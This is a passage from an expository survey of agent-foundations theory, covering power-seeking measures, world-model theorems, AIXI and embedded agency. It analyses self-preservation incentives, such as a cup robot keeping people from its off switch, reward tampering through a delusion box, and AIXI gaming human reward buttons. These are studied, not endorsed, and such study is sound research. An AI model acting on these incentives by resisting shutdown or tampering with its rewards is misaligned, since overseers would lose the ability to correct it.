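Real choices are rarely so easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank *all* pairs of branches and still predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster gets expected utility 1 from the first branch and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and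 1/2 from the second. Which branch gives the agent more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competing powers like the present one. Near-absolute power is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and it would tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, when a group of very deferential friends orders pizza, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

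### Goals with an "I", a deadline or a role

In the theorems on Markov decision processes, rewards are assigned to states that somebody has labelled from outside. "The cup is on the desk" describes such a state, and a robot with that goal has little reason to resist being switched off if an identical robot will finish the delivery. A robot with a deictic goal, such as "the cup I am carrying reaches the desk in front of me", has a stronger reason to resist, because another robot's delivery wouldn't achieve its goal.

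One can write such a goal as a reward function by adding to each state a mark for which robot is "I" and a record of what it was carrying. But many permutations of that function would reward delivering CUP-17 and not CUP-18, a difference that a purely deictic robot cannot detect. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can allow for this by letting us count only the settings the robot could have. We then have to show that enough of the necessary permutations remain within that smaller set, which we can't infer from the original count of states.

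A deadline changes the result more. If the robot cares only about deliveries before ten o'clock, every state after ten is equally good, and any permutation that makes some of those states better than others removes the deadline. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. At the extreme, Turner and colleagues find that an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the reward of the next state, has no tendency towards the side with more options when rewards are independent and identically distributed. However, a robot with an undelivered cup still has a reason to keep people away from the switch until ten, and the deadline does not weaken that reason before then.

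A role can give an agent a reason to accept being switched off or a reason to resist it. The night robot's role may include rolling onto the pad when the day robot arrives, which makes switching off part of doing its job well. A security robot's role may instead require it to stay at its post. Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power as such and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Someone who trains an assistant for a role does know something about it, but still needs evidence that the training worked.

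The theorems on Markov decision processes also assume a single agent with a single reward function throughout the episode. Bostrom observed that software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, so they might care more about the survival of their goals than of any particular machine. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve even its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. This claim about rationality is plausible, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that ranks possible futures by its present goals. Such an agent will usually prefer futures in which it keeps those goals, as Gallow's result also suggests.

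### Maximizing and merely finishing the job

Some self-protective and resource-securing behaviour needs no utility function. A planner like STRIPS has only a description of the states it should reach, but if its model includes a person about to press the off switch and the fact that a switched-off robot cannot move, it may find a plan that begins by blocking the person's way. Pengi, a program that played a video game, didn't even have a description of goal states. It kept its penguin alive because its programmers had wired in ways of dodging bees. An agent that reliably completes a three-week task has to keep its battery charged and its access to the building valid, whether or not its preferences are complete. Competence at long tasks is enough to explain why the agent secures these things, but not whether it will ask for them or take them without permission.

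But the planner doesn't acquire resources without limit, because it stops once the cup is on the desk. Bostrom argued that an expected-utility maximizer with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might never stop, because it could always use more resources to check its count. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of error, and each check, with any repair, halves that chance. If success has a utility of 1, the first four checks add 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625 to its expected utility. It keeps checking forever if the checks have no other effect on its utility, but stops after three if each one also subtracts 0.001. To predict that it would take over a planet to keep checking, we need to know that it weighs tiny gains in probability against everything else it cares about, and that nothing else outweighs them.

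## Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

A planner like STRIPS can plan to keep people from its off switch only if its world model includes the people and the switch. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that any sufficiently capable agent will have such a model, even if nobody built one into it. Researchers have been trying to prove something like this since 1970, but roboticists have built machines that seem to work without a world model.

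### Robots without maps

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better to use the world itself as its model. A map of an office goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, but a robot that looks often enough doesn't need to remember where the chairs were.

Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects pushing harder. Another layer made Allen wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

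Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. Its arm felt its way towards a can, and its fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between them. No part of the program signalled to the hand that the arm had found a can. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, although nobody had programmed it to accept one. Like Pengi, Herbert completed a task of several steps without a stored plan, but it did so with a body and real sensors, which Pengi lacked.

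### The good regulator theorem

Two decades earlier, the engineer Roger Conant and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They studied *regulators*, which respond to events in a system to keep the outcome steady. They measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

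Suppose the cup robot crosses a floor that may tilt left, tilt right or stay level. The robot can lean left, lean right or stand upright, and the coffee stays in the cup if its lean cancels the tilt. When the floor tilts left, the robot sometimes leans right and sometimes stands upright and spills. It could lower the entropy by always responding to a left tilt with the action that produces whichever outcome is more common overall. If this changed the split between dry trips and trips with a spill from 80/20 to 90/10, the entropy would fall from 0.72 to 0.47 bits.

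A regulator that makes the entropy of outcomes as low as possible therefore never lets the same event lead to different outcomes. It may still have several responses to an event that all lead to the same outcome, but we can keep one and drop the others. This leaves a rule that assigns a single response to each event, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system.

The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. It covers only the *simplest* optimal regulators. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good ways of leaning does just as well without being a model, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. A rule can also count as a model without containing any information about the system. If the robot has a self-levelling tray, standing upright is the right response to every tilt, so "always stand upright" counts as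 a model of the floor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, because a robot that spills every cup has an outcome entropy of zero.

Conant and Ashby's proof concerns only how consistently a regulator responds. A regulator can satisfy it without containing anything from which one could predict what its environment will do next. Conant and Ashby nevertheless thought they had shown that engineers must build a model when designing a regulator, and that they had given brain science a theoretical basis.

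### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use *world model* in a predictive sense. For them it is an estimate, within a stated error, of the probability of each next state given the present state and action. They make the following assumptions about the environment:

- It is a Markov decision process without the rewards, and has finitely many states and at least two actions.
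- The agent sees the true state.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The theorem uses goals written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operators *now*, *next* and *eventually* are enough for the theorem. "Eventually be in the kitchen" is a simple goal. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of steps in it. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

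The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. An agent with *failure rate* δ must achieve every goal up to depth *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible policy's probability of success. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or built, or on whether its preferences obey any axioms.

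Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an action that works half the time and an agent with no failures, this comes to √[0.5 / (*n* − 1)]. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. Greater depth can make up for frequent failures. With δ = 0.9, a depth of 501 guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

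The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a lift jams 1% of the time, an agent without failures at depth 51 might yield an estimate that is off by 0.02, twice the true probability. Richens and colleagues note that a limited agent may never have to learn about unlikely transitions.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose the cup robot grasps a wet cup successfully 80% of the time, and somebody who doesn't know this figure wants to find it. They give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

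- turn left now, then try the grasp 25 times and succeed *at most k* times
- turn right now, then try the grasp 25 times and succeed *more than k* times

The robot has to commit itself with its first move, so the questioner needs to see only that move. A perfect robot turns right when *k* is 19, because the chance of more than 19 successes is 62%, and left when *k* is 20, because the chance of more than 20 is 42%. The switch at 20 gives an estimate of 20/25, or 0.8. A robot with a small failure rate may switch a little too early or too late, and the error bound allows for this. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (get into position and grasp, then get the specified result) and the opening turn adds one, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51.

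These goals are bets, because the robot can't influence whether a grasp succeeds. Once it has turned, it can only keep going back for another attempt, so it needs to know which result is more likely. The proof uses only about *n* of these goals for each transition, so the agent need not be good at every goal of that depth. The proof does require the robot to aim for failures as willingly as for successes, which it would rarely be asked to do in practice.

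The probabilities in Savage's theorem are the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues recover facts about the environment because they measure the agent's success in that environment. If an agent is competent only according to its own mistaken model, the same procedure returns that model.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, training ten agents on each amount. The recovered probabilities had these average errors:

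| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped the experienced agents most, and added little beyond a depth of 50. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked because they did well on average. But these agents had learned explicit models from experience and used them for planning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can extract an existing model, but it didn't test agents built without one.

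Theorem 2 concerns *myopic* agents, which are good only at goals that their next action must achieve. Such an agent's policy doesn't put any bound on the transition probabilities. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whether the desired result follows 1% or 99% of the time. In other environments, the policy does give some information about how actions compare. If a myopic robot always uses two hands to pick up a cup, we can infer that two hands work at least as well as one, but not how often either works.

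### Randomized agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that even an agent that acts at random can't do well without learning something, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is necessary because a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its coin tosses reveal nothing. Below that limit, a robot has to favour the likelier bet when the odds are lopsided enough.

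The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the depth halves it, but the bound is looser. For an agent without failures and an action that works half the time, the bound is about 0.18 at depth 51, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by showing that two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. By contrast, "at most 20 successes in 25 attempts" covers millions of possible sequences, which an agent must handle as a single goal. A robot whose grasp slips 20% of the time should bet on seven good grasps in a row (21%) over a slip at the first attempt (20%), but prefer the slip to eight good grasps (17%). Those two choices show that the chance of a slip is between 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't randomize and have a failure rate below one half, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to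 (log *n*)/*n*, much faster than 1/√*n*.

The theorem for randomized agents extends to hidden states, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot in total darkness can place its bet, turn left or right, and then wander at random. It will eventually try the grasp 25 times, and because the goal has no deadline, wandering works as well as any other method. The robot may meet the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the robot needs to understand only the arithmetic of the bet, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

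### The theorist's states and goals

The robot in the dark can succeed only because somebody else knows which state it is in and keeps count. The goals are about true states, described in a vocabulary that the theorist supplies. If the goals were about what the agent observes, the theorem would fail. Cifuentes gives the case in which every state produces the same observation. The best policy is then the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover them from it. It is an open problem which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases.

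This matters on a situated account, because a robot with purely deictic goals can't tell CUP-17 from CUP-18. If CUP-17 is slippery and CUP-18 isn't, a questioner who can tell them apart could ask about each separately, but the robot could only answer about cups in general. Its competence would imply that it has a model in its own terms. That model might be all it needs for deliveries, but it would not be the model in the theorem.

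The assumption that every state can lead to every other is hard to maintain for an embedded agent. The proof requires the robot to keep returning for another attempt, which it may be unable to do after falling down the stairs. Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown requires a state that the agent can never leave, so that result and this theorem cannot both apply to the same description of an office. The theorem also requires fixed transition probabilities. Because a gripper wears out with use, the probabilities stay fixed only if the state includes the gripper's condition, which makes part of the agent's body part of its environment.

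The size of the environment is another difficulty. The test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, which fit in a small memory. An office described by 1,000 yes-or-no facts has 2^1000 possible states, and no physical robot can store a separate number for each. The robot has to rely on regularities, such as wet cups being as slippery in the library as in the kitchen. Where there are no regularities, it will fail at some goals. For an agent much smaller than its world, the theorem is therefore most useful as a limit on how competent the agent can be. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

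### A recoverable model and a used one

Suppose two robots turn the same way for every value of *k* in the grasping bet. One stores the number 0.8 and calculates the odds each time. The other uses a table with 26 entries, "right" for 0 to 19 and "left" for 20 to 25. The questioner recovers 0.8 from both, although the table doesn't contain that number and the second robot never predicts anything. An engineer may have used a model to work out the entries and then discarded it.

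If new rubber fingers raise the grasp's success rate to 0.9, changing one number in the first robot corrects all its choices about that grasp, but somebody has to rewrite the second robot's table entry by entry. Anyone who hopes to predict or correct an agent by editing its world model needs the agent to be like the first robot, but Theorem 1 applies equally to both. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning.

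Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so a table covering all of them would soon outgrow any possible memory, and no real agent could be one. But as Chapman answered Ginsberg, a compact program can exploit structure without listing cases. A stored model with a planner is one such program, and may well be the most natural one, but neither theorem excludes others. To find out what a particular agent does, researchers have to look inside it, for instance by altering its internal activity and checking whether its choices change as a model would predict.

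A recovered model also leaves out some causal facts. Suppose a lamp on the coffee machine and a light in the kitchen always come on together. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp's circuit controls the light or the reverse, so a robot can perform perfectly on every goal without knowing which is true. That knowledge matters once an electrician changes the wiring. Richens and colleagues infer from this, and from an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

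### What remains of Brooks's position

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, and conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. *Model-free* methods train a policy directly, without building a predictive model. They are attractive partly because they seem to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. If the theorem's conditions hold, that difficulty is unavoidable, because any training method that produces a general agent must put this information about the world into the policy.

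But Brooks objected mainly to explicit representations that a robot consults before it acts, and an agent can satisfy the theorem without having any. His advice to look at the world instead of remembering it is also still partly right. The bets require the robot to choose before it has tried a single grasp. If it could practise on 25 wet cups before choosing, it could start out knowing nothing and still bet sensibly. It would need little memory if it left a chalk mark on the floor for each slip. Practice isn't always possible, though, and a robot that must handle a steep staircase correctly on its first attempt needs to know about the stairs already.

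The theorem does not apply to Herbert, which has one built-in task, does not take goals as input, and so has no failure rate across goals. The same is true of an office robot that makes the same few deliveries every day. If it always takes the lift and has no failures, an observer learns only that the lift is at least as likely as the stairs to get the cup there. The chances could be 99% by lift and 98% by stairs, or 30% by lift and 2% by stairs.

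So the argument does not cover competence at a narrow set of routine tasks, but the set may not have to grow much before it does. If the robot accepts a route that requires grasping a wet cup when the alternative route works 75% of the time, and refuses it when the alternative works 85% of the time, anyone who knows those two figures can infer that the grasp works between 75% and 85% of the time. The robot's choices across sufficiently varied tasks would therefore reveal much of what the artificial bets reveal. Richens and colleagues suspect that many sets of simple tasks would be enough, but they have not characterized those sets.

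*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines an intermediate case, replacing the guarantee over all goals with separate guarantees for goals that isolate a single transition. An agent may well be more reliable on these goals than it is in general. This is closer to the uneven competence of people and robots. For example, it might be possible to extract an excellent model of the gripper from a delivery robot, but no model of the fire escape. Separate guarantees also fit the original proof, which estimates each transition's probability from bets about that transition alone.

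A routine agent might still have a world model. It could have learned a good one but plan badly with it, in which case its failures would hide how good the model is. The theorem gives no reason either to expect a model in such an agent or to rule one out.

### Beliefs that an observer can supply

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby failed to show that every good regulator is a model. They prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator, even Herbert, but the model in it depends partly on the observer.

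Take a hot plate that keeps coffee between 60 and 63 °C. While it is on, the coffee warms by one degree a minute, and while it is off, the coffee cools by one degree a minute. A sensor signals "hot" when the coffee reaches 63, which switches the plate off, and "cold" when it reaches 60, which switches the plate on. Virgo and colleagues would first have an observer choose a *good set* of combined states of plate and coffee, here those with the coffee between 60 and 63. The observer then looks for a *regulating set*, a collection of good states that the system never leaves once it is in it. For the hot plate, that set is:

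- plate on, with the coffee at 60, 61 or 62
- plate off, with the coffee at 61, 62 or 63

The plate's "belief" is whatever temperatures the regulating set pairs with its present state. When the plate is on, the observer says it believes the coffee is at 60, 61 or 62. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the coffee was at one of these temperatures and warming by a degree a minute would expect 61, 62 or 63 a minute later. If the sensor then gave no signal, they could rule out 63, leaving 61 or 62. The plate stays on, and its belief is again 60, 61 or 62, which is less precise than the person's but not wrong. If the sensor signals "hot", the person would conclude that the coffee is at 63. The plate switches off, and its new belief includes 63.

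Virgo and colleagues consider a setting where time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. They prove that whenever an agent can keep the combined system in the good set, an observer can assign the agent beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. This holds even if the agent can't see everything around it, and whether it regulates its surroundings or its own body.

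The attributed beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes and amounts to "things are in the regulating set, and will stay there". The hot plate's beliefs are nearly as trivial, but they respond to evidence. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects would follow what the detective actually finds out.

The theorem reconciles Conant and Ashby's claim with the success of robots built without maps. But if every successful regulator has a model, having one no longer distinguishes a robot that carries a map from one that follows reflexes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The useful question is then how much the beliefs attributed to a robot change with what happens to it, which Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a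 way to measure. The observer also has to decide where the agent ends and what it is trying to do, which raises the wider question of whether goals belong to a system at all.

### How far the term stretches

Agre complained that a term like *plan* can stretch to fit any case. The same applies to *model*, and Conant and Ashby saw this danger in their own work. After listing many kinds of similarity that might count as modelling, they admitted that one could seemingly make the claim in their title true just by adjusting the definitions. They replied that they had picked out one case worth stating.

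The term's meaning hasn't settled since. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls it "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers use the term for models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Under Zhu's own definition, a system has a world model if it has learned to represent something about how its environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes, and if this helps with understanding, predicting or deciding. This definition covers nearly anything useful a machine has learned about its surroundings.

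A fair test of Agre's charge is to ask, for each definition, which systems lack a world model:

| Source | What counts as a model | Example of a system without one |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A rule giving one response to each event | A regulator that tosses a coin between equally good responses |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that one can calculate from the agent's choices, within a stated error | A myopic agent |
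| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can assign and update consistently | None among successful regulators |
| Zhu | A learned representation that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions | A hot plate, which has learned nothing |

The charge is right about the term as the field uses it, because a speaker who switches between these rows can defend "every capable agent has a world model" against any example. The charge is wrong about Theorem 1, because Theorem 2 provides a clear counterexample for its definition and somebody could find a case that violates its error bound.

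People also overextend the theorem when they draw practical lessons from it. Richens and colleagues say that it motivates architectures with an explicit model, which designers can inspect and plan with. Those are good reasons to build one, but the theorem establishes only that a general agent's choices carry the information such a model would hold. The robot with the table meets that condition without an explicit model. To argue from the theorem for building explicit models, one needs further evidence that they are easier to learn, need less computation to run or are safer to correct.

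## AIXI and the boundary between agent and environment

Most of the theorems about world models treat the agent as separate from its environment, receiving states and returning actions. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It makes the same division, explicitly enough that one can trace what depends on it. Hutter combined reinforcement learning with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. AIXI starts out knowing only that some computer program could produce its environment.

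### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI sends an action *a* to the environment and gets back an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*, which together make up a *percept*. At step *k*, planning as far as step *m*, it chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program *q* for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program for a universal computer U and a hypothesis about the environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a Turing machine that receives the agent's actions on an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. A program stays in the sum only if it exactly reproduces the percepts so far, given the actions so far. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a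 version of Occam's razor, although a program's length depends partly on the programming language. The square bracket adds up the rewards, each Σ averages over possible percepts, and each max picks the best action given what AIXI will have seen by then.

Suppose AIXI controls the cup robot with ten steps left, and only two programs fit its experience. In the 20-bit program the kitchen is behind the left-hand door, and in the 22-bit program it is behind the right-hand one. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The correct door brings a reward of 1 at every remaining step, while the other locks behind the robot and brings nothing. Going left at once has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Reading the sign on the wall uses up one step but shows which door is correct, so its expected reward is 9. AIXI therefore reads the sign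 to maximize expected reward, without needing a separate drive to explore.

Solomonoff's weights give a strong guarantee about prediction. If a 1,000-bit program describes the environment, the total log loss of AIXI's predictions will exceed that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however many predictions it makes. The guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of those actions but generally not of others. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can always determine whether another program will ever print its next output.

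### The anvil

The form of AIXI's hypotheses separates the agent from its environment. Every *q* takes actions as input and returns percepts, so none describes where the actions come from. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose every later action in the same way, whatever happens, so events in the environment can change later actions only through the percepts AIXI receives. AIXI can't appear in any of its own hypotheses, because they are computable and it is not.

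*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) explores the consequences in an imaginary dialogue based on arguments by Yudkowsky. Suppose a good approximation of AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory and can drop an anvil on that computer. A person in its place would expect the anvil to end their thinking, but AIXI predicts that it will keep receiving percepts and making choices. If it has learned that grit sometimes collects on its camera lens, it may even predict a clearer view once the camera is gone. A scanner pointed at its own transistors wouldn't help, because AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings without concluding that its future choices depend on the transistors.

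Hutter suggested that a person could steer AIXI away from danger with reward and punishment buttons. *The Problem with AIXI* gives several reasons why this may fail. AIXI would learn what its programmers think is dangerous, and they can be wrong. It might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and think the guess worth testing. It would also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button.

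The objection needs a qualification, because some programs stop printing after the anvil drops. These programs contribute no further reward, so AIXI would avoid the anvil if it gave them enough weight. In the discussion under the essay, Bensinger answered that a halting program describes everything coming to an end, not a world that carries on without AIXI. That is true, but the difference doesn't matter to an agent deciding whether to drop an anvil. A bigger problem is that AIXI has no good way to learn which events would destroy it, since it can't reason that it resembles the other machines it has seen destroyed. Damage that leaves the computer running is even harder to handle, because no program *q* describes a situation where percepts keep arriving but a broken mechanism picks the actions.

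Other readers defended AIXI. One, a parent, pointed out that children also make fatal mistakes unless adults stop them. Another imagined a single AIXI running on several machines that share data. It could discover that when one machine is destroyed, it can no longer see or act there, and so learn to protect them all. Another proposed fix has AIXI recalculate what it would have chosen at each past step and compare this with what its arm did. If engineers first tamper harmlessly with the computer, AIXI could learn that interference corrupts its actions and infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. Even then, it would regard only the execution of its choices as physical, not the process of choosing.

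### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as a good theory of agents like Alexei, their video-game player. They want an equally good theory of Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so it makes sense to look for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her decision is itself a fact about the world and only one of her possible actions will ever happen. They divide the resulting difficulties into four problems.

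The problem of *decision* is how an agent that can reason about its own program can compare actions. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent proved the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", it would take the five. The part about the ten would then be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first half is always true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove that this is so. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five.

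*Embedded world models* have to fit inside an agent smaller than its world, so the truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the lift comes promptly 50% of the time, but the cup robot considers only two hypotheses, 40% and 60%. Each prompt arrival multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each late one divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, ten more prompt arrivals than late ones bring the odds to about 58 to 1. A later run of late arrivals will reverse them, and the robot will keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones and plans for the worst case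 in each set.

*Robust delegation* concerns later versions of Emmy, or machines she builds, that are smarter than she is. She has to rely on them even though she can't predict what they will do. If she trusts them because she trusts whatever her own reasoning proves, Löb's theorem makes her inconsistent. If she trusts them without any justification, she can put off a task forever, because each day's Emmy is confident that the next day's Emmy will do it.

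*Subsystem alignment* concerns the parts of a single agent. An agent building a house might assign the stairs to a subprogram that optimizes only for stairs and builds them at the expense of the rest of the house. If the agent instead gives the subprogram the whole goal, the subprogram becomes a second house-builder, and the agent has saved no work.

### An agent that can edit its inputs

Researchers who work with AIXI have removed the boundary between agent and environment one piece at a time. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives the agent a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that runs any program the agent writes for it. The agent can use the box to replace its observations or leave them unchanged. The paper considers four variants of AIXI, mostly through informal arguments.

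An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of *r*, it starts doing so once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 / (2 − *r*), if not sooner. For *r* = 0.5, this threshold is 67%. An agent with a goal stated in terms of its observations uses the box to show itself those observations. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly sets the box to print something predictable. The exception is an agent that tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because the box can only show what the agent itself has programmed.

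Ring and Orseau then also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. In one special case they examined, the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton that always sees a reward of zero. With the box switched on, the original agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This argument for self-preservation depends on what the agent's goal is about, though it doesn't involve counting reward functions.

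AIXI's goal is to maximize a sum of numbers that arrive on an input channel, so anyone who can tamper with the channel can satisfy the goal. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an alternative by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent predicts what would happen under each plan and evaluates the result with its present utility function. A plan to tamper with its own inputs scores badly by that standard, so the agent has no incentive to choose it. The delusion-box result therefore holds for goals about inputs but fails for many goals about the world beyond them. Dewey's approach still requires someone to specify a utility function about the world.

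### An agent that its environment computes

A year later, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separate computer that had been running the agent. Programmers write an initial string π₁ of limited length, and the environment does everything else, including the agent's thinking. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

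Here ρ gives the probability of each string the environment could turn the current one into next, *u* is a utility function, and γₜ is the weight on step *t*. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value. The formula has no symbols for actions or observations.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 for each step that the heart survives. Small moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square must lead to cells that dodge or block them. Those cells don't need to represent the utility function. The heart may drift out of its original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may soon disappear. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only real choice is the programmers' choice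 of π₁, and they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

This framework handles the anvil problem, but it undermines the idea of a universally good agent. When the environment contains the agent's program, every reward-seeking agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no reward-seeking agent can do as well as all the others in every environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. They are right that a boundary remains, because the designer has beliefs ρ and a utility function *u* and picks the best option, much as AIXI does.

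### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make a smaller change. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts given its actions. *Joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's theory to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both, so its own actions count as evidence about which program that is. It still chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

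Many people had assumed that this agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. They examined a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule whatever the actions are. They prove that some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI's predictions from ever converging to the rule, and that the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts approaches zero.

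A small change to the probabilities removes the failure in deterministic environments. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If they give 0.6 to a "1" and 0.1 to a "0", *normalization* divides both by 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With normalized probabilities, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether anything similar holds in environments with an element of chance is an open problem. However, the missing 0.3 was the only probability the theory left for the percepts ending, so a normalized agent is certain that they will continue.

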